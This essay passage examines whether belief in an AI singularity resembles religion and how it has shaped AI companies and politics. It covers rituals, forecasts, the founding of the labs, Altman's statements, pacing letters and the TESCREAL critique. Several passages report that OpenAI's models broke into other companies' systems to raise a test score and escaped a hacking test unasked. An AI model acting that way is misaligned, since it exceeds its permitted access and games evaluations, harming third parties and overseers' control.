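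In her paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler reads the affair as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in a part of life that people regard as secular. She doesn't try to settle whether Roko's logic works. She finds it significant that a community that defines itself against religion reinvented one of religion's old arguments. Some LessWrong users saw the likeness themselves and said they had first heard the idea in Sunday school. Singler said in The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* that the community was "adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes".

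Singler's interpretation fits the readers who lost sleep over the argument, but it is harder to apply to the majority, who thought the argument was bad and said so. She also treats the singularity as a being with its own intentions, while most believers write about it as an event, so it sounds more like a god in her account than in theirs.

### Candles, pledges and a church

Some of the community's practices look religious because their founders copied religion on purpose. In December 2011 Raymond Arnold, a former Catholic who had recently discovered the rationalists, invited 19 friends to a New York apartment to try out a new holiday. He told Religion News Service that the community had "radically expanded my sense of how much sacredness I could feel".

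Arnold's friends lit the room with oil lamps, plasma balls and toy lightsabers, then put them out one at a time until one candle was left. They told stories about a universe that is often cold and uncaring, put out the candle and sat together in the dark. Then they turned the lights back on and sang about the future. According to the organisers' website, Secular Solstice, 50 people came the next year and 150 the year after.

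Rationalists in many cities now hold a Solstice each winter. Arnold's versions last about two hours and are roughly three-quarters music. Religion News Service's *Hacking the good from religion at a secular solstice* (2018) describes one in a Manhattan theatre, where a man in a black robe gave speeches and people rose to call out "I am here". Screwtape's *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (2026) outlines a typical programme. The first part celebrates inventions such as electric heating, the second covers disease, hunger and worse dangers, and the third describes hopes for what people could still achieve.

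AI is now one of those dangers. At a recent Solstice in the San Francisco Bay Area, Arnold whispered into the microphone, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought it might be the last Solstice, according to Interfaith America's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*.

This is clearly a religious ceremony by a functional definition, because it has ritual, a congregation and a message about what matters most. But it involves no worship, and the dark part of the evening is about how no one is looking after humanity. People can also enjoy it without expecting a singularity, and most respondents to the 2023 LessWrong census had never been to a meetup.

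Some of the community's other habits also resemble religious ones. Effective altruists can pledge to give away at least 10% of their income for the rest of their working lives, which resembles a tithe, although donations to a malaria charity also count. A Facebook group of enthusiasts came closer to missionary work by asking members to message friends or strangers about the singularity at 20:45 on the first day of every month. The group chose that time because it expected the singularity by 2045.

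Only a few people have gone as far as founding a church. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped develop Google's self-driving cars, set up Way of the Future in California in 2015. Its stated purpose was to develop and promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski was its unpaid chief executive, and the church was tax-exempt as a religious organisation. It taught that a superintelligence could count as a god because it would be so much more capable than people, and that accepting this would help humans and machines live together.

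Levandowski closed the church by early 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. He revived it in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. Some commentators wondered whether the church was a joke or a tax arrangement. The sum in its accounts had not changed between 2017 and the closure, which suggests that the congregation was not very active.

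Way of the Future comes closer than anything else in the movement to meeting both definitions, but hardly any believers joined it. Its teaching also conflicts with the views of the largest camps. MIRI expects an unaligned superintelligence to be indifferent to people, in which case worshipping it would not help.

### What believers say in reply

Their simplest reply is that they don't believe in God, and the census confirms that most rationalists are atheists. This answers Tylor's definition but not Geraci's argument, since the authors he studied were nearly all atheists too. Torres even treats the atheism as part of the explanation. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns quotes Torres describing the founders as "20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides. Torres grew up among evangelicals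 who expected the end times, and later joined the transhumanists before turning against them. That makes Torres a good witness to how similar the two groups can feel, but it doesn't show that most believers came to the idea for the same reasons.

Believers also point out that they state probabilities and change their dates. Changing dates doesn't by itself distinguish them from religious groups, which do it too. The American preacher William Miller took a passage in the Book of Daniel about 2,300 days, read each day as a year, counted from 457 BC and concluded that Christ would return around 1843. His followers corrected for the lack of a year zero and settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, some set new dates, and others decided that the prophecy had come true in heaven, a claim nobody could check.

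The better test is what makes people change their forecasts. Only the failure of the predicted date could prove Miller's arithmetic wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts both earlier and later, years before the predicted dates, partly because AI systems did better or worse than they expected. Kurzweil has kept 2029 and 2045 for decades. He would say that the evidence has supported his dates, but he looks more like Miller in this respect than they do.

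*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) describes AI itself as a millenarian project, one that awaits a coming transformation of the world, because human-level AI always seems to lie in the future. That description was fair for the field's first fifty years but is less fair now, because AI has reached many of the milestones on the way, while people awaiting the Second Coming have had no way to measure progress toward it.

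The strongest reply is that the singularity has a proposed mechanism that can be tested. One enthusiast joked that if the singularity is a religion, it is the only one with a plausible mechanism of action. Anyone can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and could find that the effect is too small. But having a mechanism doesn't guarantee that people will hold a belief in a scientific spirit. Karl Marx's followers were mostly atheists and had a detailed economic theory of how capitalism would collapse, yet many of them treated the revolution as destiny. De Garis likewise treats the singularity as fate when he suggests that the rise of superintelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics.

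### Does the resemblance count against the prediction?

A forecast can sound like scripture and still be true. During the Cold War, people described nuclear war in the language of Revelation, and the missiles were real. A forecast can also be wrong without resembling any religion.

Critics often treat the resemblance to religion as if it settled the question. *Future of AI 5*, a 2016 essay by a machine-learning researcher, describes the singularity as a day of judgment, with uploading as heaven and killer robots as hell. It argues that talk about the far future distracts from present problems, such as a London hospital trust's decision to share 1.6 million patients' data with DeepMind. The privacy complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with religion. Horgan's best argument against Kurzweil in 2008 was also factual. He argued that science had made little progress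 against cancer and schizophrenia and still couldn't explain how brains produce minds.

Mareš makes a similar but milder mistake. He describes paradise and extinction as opposite myths, then suggests that the most probable future lies somewhere between them. But one of two extreme stories can still be right. If one doctor says a lump is harmless and another says it is fatal, the patient shouldn't conclude that it is probably moderately serious.

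The resemblance does matter when weighing the fact that so many intelligent people believe. Suppose someone studies the technical arguments, gives the singularity a 10% chance, and then notices a large and passionate community of believers. If such a community were five times as likely to form when the prediction is true as when it is false, the chance would rise to about 36%. But if people readily form such communities around any promise of salvation or threat of doom, this one would be about as likely to exist either way, and the chance would stay at 10%. The comparison with religion can therefore cancel the support that believers' enthusiasm seemed to give, but it can't lower the estimate below what the technical arguments justify.

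The long record of failed prophecies also deserves some weight, though it is stronger evidence against paradise than against extinction. People have promised an imminent paradise many times, and it has never come. They have also often predicted the end of humanity, but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so every prediction on record was bound to be a failure. Most of the failed prophets relied on scripture or revelation, so their failures mainly show that those are poor ways to forecast.

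Religious habits of thought could still distort a forecast that rests on real evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that compares evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers, argues that implicit religious narratives led Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger from AI relative to climate change. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. His stated reason for the hundredfold difference is that even severe warming would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might not. The difference is worth questioning, but to show bias, a critic would have to find a fault in that reasoning. Warnings about climate change can also sound apocalyptic, even though they rest on very good evidence.

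Van Geuns treats the label "secular religion" in a more useful way, as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", because it points to where people have invested their hopes. Those are good places to check for errors. For people who hope to merge with AI, one such place is the claim that an upload would still be you, since someone afraid of dying has a strong motive to accept a weak argument for it. People who expect extinction have less to gain from being right, but they may be flattered to think they are among the few who see the danger, and fear can make a vivid scenario seem more likely than it is.

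Readers of Kokotajlo or Kurzweil can test themselves by asking whether they would accept the same reasoning if it led to a dull conclusion. Someone who takes a chart of exponential growth as good evidence that they will live forever could ask how much they would bet on the price of computer memory in 2045, based on the same chart.

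## How has the belief changed AI companies and politics?

Predicting the singularity can change when it happens, or whether it happens at all. Investors who think superintelligence is close will pay for computers that speed up its development, while voters who think it will kill them may elect people who try to stop it.

Jedlička distinguishes the technological singularity, which is the arrival of a particular kind of AI, from the "social singularity", a sudden break in the way society develops that people cause by acting on the expectation that such AI is coming. Most writers treat the two as one event. A reaction counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect how companies build AI or how governments control it, which excludes ordinary protests and slow regulation.

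The social break can come before the technological singularity. It might speed up AI, or it might prevent the singularity, in which case the prediction would have been self-defeating. Jedlička compares this with Marx's prediction of a conflict between workers and capitalists. Marx's followers used the prediction to organise workers, and his opponents organised against them. Jedlička also accepts that people might ignore the warnings, or that revolts might fail and leave the existing order stronger.

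The distinction is useful, but Jedlička doesn't say how strong a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so people could argue about whether one had happened, just as they do about a technological singularity. The belief's clearest effects so far have been on AI companies, and these effects began when AI could still do very little.

### From the Summit to the laboratories

DeepMind is the best-documented link between the community and the industry. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on one of his essays in 2008, founded the company in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, partly in the hope of meeting Peter Thiel, one of the event's funders. They met him at a party at his house, where Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked about chess instead of asking for money. Thiel invited them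 back to present their plans, and his fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Another was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky. Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a May email to Elon Musk, later released in a lawsuit between them, he wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity.

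Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large round of investment, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, took part. Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully people build it. He reasoned that a careful company could lower the risk for the whole industry if others copied its methods, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

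### Did the warnings speed up the race?

The meetings, investments and founders' statements are on record. Any claim about whether they brought superintelligence closer is an inference, because nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without them.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is a good source on OpenAI, but he may also have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky wants the company to stop.

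The belief probably changed who leads the AI industry, and may have brought today's systems forward by some years. Fear that Google would control a superintelligence led to the founding of OpenAI, and the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made Google and other companies hurry. But many of the necessary inventions came from people with other motives. Google researchers working on translation developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the chips came from a company that sold them to video game players. It is therefore much harder to argue that nobody would have built these systems without the belief.

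The belief can also cause a race even if it is false. Fisher and Severini point out that anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the world has a reason to want it first, and they suggest adding a "competition explosion" to the mechanisms believers usually discuss. Two companies could exhaust their resources racing for a decisive advantage that does not exist.

Anthropic's founding argument depends on the company's care reducing risk by more than its entry into the race increases it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a one-in-three chance of being first lowers the overall risk to about 17%. But if the added competition makes everyone hurry, and this adds five percentage points whoever wins, the risk rises to about 22%, and it would have been better not to found the company.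 Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but doesn't estimate by how much. He could fairly reply that the example leaves out what he considers the main benefit, the spread of careful habits to other companies.

### Altman and the singularity

For years AI companies avoided the word "singularity" in public, as MIRI had learned to do. Altman (2025) brought it back in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes that phrase and interprets the essay's title as an attempt to persuade readers that the change would be manageable and even mundane. Altman expected several loops to reinforce one another, with AI speeding up research, and better AI and robots building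 the infrastructure for more.

Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that people argued fiercely on social media about whether Altman was right. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his views, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

In July 2026, Altman announced that the singularity had arrived, calling it the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". Zahn reported that he also described some other companies' visions of the future as "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. But he was already having doubts. OpenAI's models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face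 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused model training, and Altman said on another podcast that the company might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt.

In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". He predicted that the next models might make it possible to invent nanobots or a space elevator. But he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, would go well for people, and he called for limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him describing himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who found this hard to accept. He doesn't think the limit has to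 last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

Sanders understood Altman to want governments to set the limit, while *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants AI companies to agree on it. The difference matters because a company can leave a voluntary agreement at any time.

Altman said in 2025 that we had passed the event horizon, the boundary a traveller crosses before reaching a black hole's singularity. In July 2026 he said we were in the singularity, but in December he said we were on the eve of it. His use of the word is therefore poor evidence of how far AI has progressed. His change of mind about limits is more informative, since limits would restrict his own company.

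### The fear of extinction reaches politics

In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei distanced himself from the people who most fear extinction, complaining that "doomerism" had often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". But he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, when such talk was at its height. In June he proposed giving the US government a narrow power to block unsafe AI.

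On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, among the signatories.

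As Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter gave competition as the reason, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but tools that let rivals check on one another could change the incentives, since a company that can see the others slowing down has less to fear from doing the same.

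State politicians wanted more. In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement from the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They told the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, and wanted it to last until safety progress had overtaken capability progress.

A few days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote on social media that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as careful. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher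 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, unusually, people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

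Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which is close to what Coxon accused his colleagues of doing. Both men could be right, since a founder's strategy can differ from the reasons employees give one another. But Amodei also makes a racing argument, about countries rather than companies, when he argues against a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

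Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and the industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while still restricting its supply of chips. On 30 November he added principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

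1. A company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and must report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test the models. The government could block a release, and even training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators must have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" must prevent full recursive self-improvement. One method is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
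5. The law should moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has started to follow some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on making future models more capable, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei suggested that the law require a much longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait is consistent with his view that no company should have to slow down alone, but it also shows that a voluntary measure may achieve little.

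*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and say AI is a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they saw in the midterm elections that voters are unhappy about AI.

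Those voters don't necessarily believe in a singularity. Many worry about their jobs or about cyberattacks, and Parthasarathy expects Congress to concentrate on national security and on AI breaking into banks and government systems. The believers' influence is easier to see in specific proposals. The heads of two of the largest AI companies have now proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement, which makes little sense to anyone who has never worried about an intelligence explosion. If the limit became law and slowed their companies down, it would be a fair example of Jedlička's social singularity. So far the results are mostly letters, essays and a delay of about two months.

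### Does talk of inevitability serve the companies?

James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture, argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that talk of an inevitable superintelligence serves the companies building it. In his view, if its arrival seems certain, the public can discuss only how to prepare for it, and not whether to build it, which voters might otherwise have decided. The companies also look like the natural people to consult.

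There is some evidence that executives talk this way. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, classified the sentences in 14 texts that leading figures in AI published between 2017 and 2025. The dominant pattern combined utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable. Another common pattern was to admit a risk and then offer more technology as the answer. But the executives differed widely, and became more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. Fourteen texts are a small sample, and another reader might classify some sentences differently.

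Marc Andreessen also thinks the warnings are self-serving, but he suspects the companies of inviting public control rather than avoiding it, as O'Sullivan does. He accuses some chief executives of exaggerating the danger so that regulation will create a "cartel" of approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and free software. Either suspicion could be true of a particular company. But if promises, warnings and requests for regulation all count as evidence of greed, anything an executive says can be explained that way. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been preparing to sell shares to the public, and it isn't obvious that warning investors about deadly risks from their products raises the share price.

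O'Sullivan's argument works best against Amodei's claim that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic is one of a handful of companies whose agreement would do most to make a pause feasible, so when its chief executive calls a pause infeasible, he helps to make it so. He argues that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals and China would carry on. That is a serious point, but they can make the same argument about Anthropic. The employees' letter is a better answer to O'Sullivan, because people who thought the pace was beyond anyone's control would not ask for the tools to control it.

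A claim's convenience to the people making it doesn't affect whether it is true. A vaccine manufacturer profits from warnings about an epidemic, but those warnings can still be accurate.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader charge. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority.

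Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the industry's attempt to build AGI. In their account, people who promise utopia and people who predict extinction both make AGI sound important enough to excuse almost any harm to people alive today. They also object to AGI on engineering grounds, because a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, can be tested against that purpose, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

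The groups do overlap. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were on the Extropians' email list, effective altruists funded MIRI, and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. There is also some basis for the link to eugenics, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a movement's intellectual origins are a weak argument against its living members. Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, was also a eugenicist, and that is no reason to distrust statistical methods.

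Members of the groups complain that the acronym treats them as one movement. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk*, which has ties to effective altruism, that Torres misunderstands the separate philosophies and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." The philosopher Seth Lazar said the account is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

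The claim that these ideologies drive the industry is the hardest to defend. MIRI wants governments to ban superintelligence, while effective accelerationists want it as soon as possible, so holding one of these ideologies doesn't predict what someone will do about AI. Coxon complained that OpenAI's staff took the stakes too lightly, which would be surprising if fear and prophecy drove the company. Google and Meta would want to sell AI even if nobody had heard of the singularity. The ideologies explain a good deal about why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist, but much less about why investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry.

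Gebru and Torres's objection about testing doesn't depend on this history. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability and attacked another company, which nobody had asked them to do. People who expect AI to cause human extinction would agree with Gebru and Torres about that danger, though the two sides rarely see each other as allies.

### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

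In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. Gebru and Torres share the editors' worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from risks such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

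*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

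Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

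| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
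| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made participants somewhat more worried about that risk but did not distract them from AI's immediate harms. Only one of the six ratings of immediate harms fell. That drop, 0.42 points in perceived impact, narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

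This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening headlines make people less concerned about other dangers. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while critics worry about years of coverage. To test that concern, researchers would have to track whether funding and legislation for present harms declined as interest in extinction grew.

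Warning about extinction may not be a good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such campaigns have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Activists who fear extinction may therefore have a practical reason to talk about the harms their critics accuse them of ignoring.
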